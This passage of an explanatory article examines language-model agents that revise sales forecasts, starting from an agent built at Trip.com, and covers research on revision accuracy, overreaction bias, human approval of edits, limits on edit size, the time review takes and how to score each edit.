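Once actual sales are available, the system compares them with both the baseline and the final forecast, then saves a note for later sessions. If an edit made the forecast worse, the language model writes a one-sentence lesson.

Liao and colleagues tested the agent's memory on three ordinary weeks in January 2026. In the second week, the agent's mean absolute percentage error was 13.15% with the memory and 12.35% without it. In the third, it was 5.23% with the memory and 7.96% without. Because the agent did slightly worse with the memory in one week and better in the other, these results don't show whether the memory helps.

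According to the notes, actual sales were 1.025 times the baseline in the first week and 1.181 times in the second, which gave the agent a reason to raise its third forecast. The increase worked this time, but an 18% gap in one week can be chance, and human planners also tend to repeat their last override whether or not they have new information.

The agent is instructed to rely first on measured results from the memory, then on lessons from past mistakes, then on sales in the same period of earlier years, and last on instructions from users. An edit that rests only on a user's instruction gets a confidence of 0.3. This ranking is a reasonable defence against optimistic sales staff, but it also puts private information last. If a planner hears that a rival airline will leave the route next week, there may be no past case to support the edit.

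### Other language models that revise forecasts

Tests on one route can't show how often such an agent would help. In one early comparison, *Human vs Large Language Models* (Abolghasemi, Ganbold and Rotaru, 2023), 123 people and five language models forecast retail sales with the help of a statistical forecast. ChatGPT-4 and Bing did about as well as the people, the other three models did worse, and both groups made larger errors during promotions. Those models are now several generations old.

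Newer language models can revise forecasts well when given the right information. *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (Ashok, Williams and colleagues, 2025) used 71 hand-made tasks in which an accurate forecast depends on a piece of text, such as a note that past zeros were due to maintenance. The time-series model Chronos had an error score of 0.492. The score fell to 0.167 when GPT-5.2 corrected Chronos's forecasts, compared with 0.271 when GPT-5.2 forecast from scratch.

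Real news is less helpful. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 190 real series of Google searches, commodity prices and exchange rates, with web descriptions of related events. In the table, a seasonal naive forecast would have an error of 1.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| TimesFM alone | 0.645 |
| Language model alone | 0.650 |
| Language model rewrites TimesFM's forecast | 0.653 |
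| Language model revises it by writing code | 0.713 |
| Language model revises it with a fixed set of functions | 0.720 |
| Average of TimesFM and the language model | 0.619 |

All three kinds of revision made TimesFM's forecasts worse on average. Revisions made with a fixed set of functions, the method closest to Trip.com's permitted edits, performed worst. Restricting the edits makes them easier to check but doesn't ensure that they are correct.

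Averaging the two forecasts did best, probably because their errors were partly different. But averaging would keep only half the effect of a definite fact, such as a route closure, just as it does when planners average.

The language model revised forecasts better when the researchers gave it one past example and an explicit option to change nothing. On a smaller set of forecasts, this cut the error from 0.782 to 0.707, while TimesFM alone had an error of 0.750. Trip.com's agent has similar features, a memory and a rule for skipping edits, which may partly explain why it did well. The revision tests used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now old, but an early trial of reasoning models, including GPT-5, found no clear advantage.

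Like human planners, language models do better when the baseline is weak. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) let a language model override a formula for ordering stock in 1,320 simulated cases. The formula couldn't detect sudden shifts in demand or use product descriptions, and it started with only five past values. The formula alone scored 0.445 for profit, the language model alone scored 0.494, and the language model that could override the formula scored 0.538.

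### Overreaction

A language model may also share people's habit of reading too much into the latest figures. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, repeated an experiment on human forecasters with Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized Chinese model. They measured overreaction by estimating $b$ in

$$\text{actual} - \text{forecast} = a + b \times \text{latest change in the forecast}$$

If the model uses new data correctly, $b$ is zero. A negative $b$ means forecasts tend to be too high after the model raises them and too low after it lowers them. For series in which past values don't help predict the next one, $b$ was −0.456, so when the model raised a forecast by 10, the new forecast was typically about 4.6 too high. For series in which every change is permanent, $b$ was −0.260. People in the original experiment showed the same pattern.

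Earlier research cited by Gao and colleagues found that telling a model to be rational has little effect. Further training on correct forecasts worked much better and cost a few hundred dollars. Afterwards, $b$ was between −0.073 and −0.027, which was not significantly different from zero.

The bias varies by model. In tests of short-term forecasts, *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) found that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were largely rational, while smaller models were biased. The large models showed human-like biases when they forecast further ahead. Neither study covers the leading models of late 2026, so a company would have to test its own agent as far ahead as it forecasts in practice. If the agent overreacts and the company can't retrain it, the company could shrink the agent's edits with the kind of formula that Fildes and Goodwin used on planners' edits.

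### Approving the evidence

When software makes both the baseline and the override, an analyst can still decide whether the evidence justifies the edit, but must also check the number. Ashok and colleagues found an "execution gap", in which a model correctly explains how a piece of text should change the forecast but then fails to change it properly, so an analyst who read only the explanations would have approved some poor forecasts. The best models explained the effect correctly and cut the error by at least half in 75% of the tasks.

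An explanation can also be right about past data but out of date for the forecast period. In an example from *World2TS* (2026), power cuts from a storm plausibly explained earlier low energy demand. A language model extended that effect into the forecast, which raised the error by 93.1%. It would have been useful for a reviewer to ask when the power cuts were due to end.

The source itself may be wrong. *TSFM Meets LLM* (2026) used 1,000 artificial series to test a system that combines a forecasting model with text. Accurate text improved the forecasts, and text that described the opposite trend made them worse. Confidently wrong forecasts from the language model did the most harm, so a high confidence score doesn't justify skipping the check. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that outside evidence is only as reliable as its source, and suggest that future versions ask users to approve high-impact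 edits.

Some evidence suggests that human approval helps. Baek and colleagues had 69 participants in a classroom play an inventory game in several ways. When participants saw the language model's recommendation and reasoning before each decision, they scored 0.534, compared with 0.482 for the language model alone. When they could only give it general guidance every four rounds, the score was 0.464. People helped most when the language model had missed something, such as an order that never arrived. But each participant managed one product at a time, and an analyst with thousands of forecasts can't give every edit that much attention.

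### Limits on the size of edits

Trip.com's checks control where the agent can make edits, but the paper describes no limit on their size. An edit that cuts sales to zero for a month could pass if it had the right format.

A fixed limit on the size of the agent's edits would work poorly. The baseline for the Spring Festival averaged roughly 1,180 a day, so a 20% limit would have kept the forecast at about 940 or above. Actual sales were about 320, so the average error would have been more than 600 instead of 102. It would be better to let small edits through automatically and hold large ones until someone approves them.

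*Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for forecasting drug sales, includes a workflow of this kind. It queues forecasts for review according to criteria such as the volume affected and recent bias, and shows the reviewer why each one is there. The reviewer can accept, adjust, postpone or escalate each forecast. The design also separates approval from publication, so that nobody mistakes a reviewed forecast for one that has reached the planning system.

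### The time it takes to check

In a July 2026 survey for the software vendor Datarails, 270 finance leaders at large American companies said their teams spent an average of 26% of the workday verifying or correcting AI output (Bacudo, 2026, *CFOs spend 26% of time checking AI outputs, survey finds*). The most common reason for not fully relying on AI for critical tasks was that they couldn't audit it (75%), followed by concerns about accuracy (71%).

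The 26% is the leaders' own estimate and covers all uses of AI in finance, not just forecasting. Datarails also stands to gain from the result, because it sells software to finance teams unhappy with their current tools. A study by two accountants' professional bodies, which don't sell such software, had similar results. *93% of Finance Professionals Question AI Insights* (2026) reports that 93% of respondents had concerns about the integrity of AI's output, and 72% had only basic generative AI skills or none.

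A log like Trip.com's should make each check faster, but the number of checks grows with the number of forecasts. The agent made four edits for one route in about four months. At that rate, a company with 500 routes would need about 167 hours to review every edit from those four months if each check took five minutes, or about 17 hours to review only the largest tenth.

Software can do some of the checking. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) describes how Microsoft has used a language model to write a report on changes to its demand plan. The report lists who made each change and why, and points out possible errors. *The Forecast Critic* (Bhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study at Amazon, tested whether language models could spot unreasonable forecasts on charts. The best model scored 0.88 on a scale where 1 means no missed errors and no false alarms, compared with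 0.97 for a human expert. All the models had the most trouble noticing when a forecast left out the usual jump in sales during a promotion. An automated checker could therefore miss the cases where the baseline forecast most needs an override.

### Scoring the agent

Because the baseline is protected, a company can calculate the forecast value added by each edit. It should also save the agent's version before an analyst changes it, and compare both with a simple rule. In this invented example, actual sales are 620.

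| Forecast | Value | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,000 | 380 |
| Last year's sales | 610 | 10 |
| After the agent's edit | 600 | 20 |
| After the analyst's change | 700 | 80 |

The agent improved the baseline by 360, but copying last year's sales would have done slightly better. The analyst then made the forecast worse by 60.

A good result may also be hard to repeat. In the Datarails survey, 56% of finance leaders said colleagues had received materially different answers from a language model given the same prompt and data. A company can run the agent several times on the same forecast before approving a large edit. If one run cuts the sales forecast by 60% and another by 20%, the analyst knows the evidence in the log isn't enough to determine the size of the edit.
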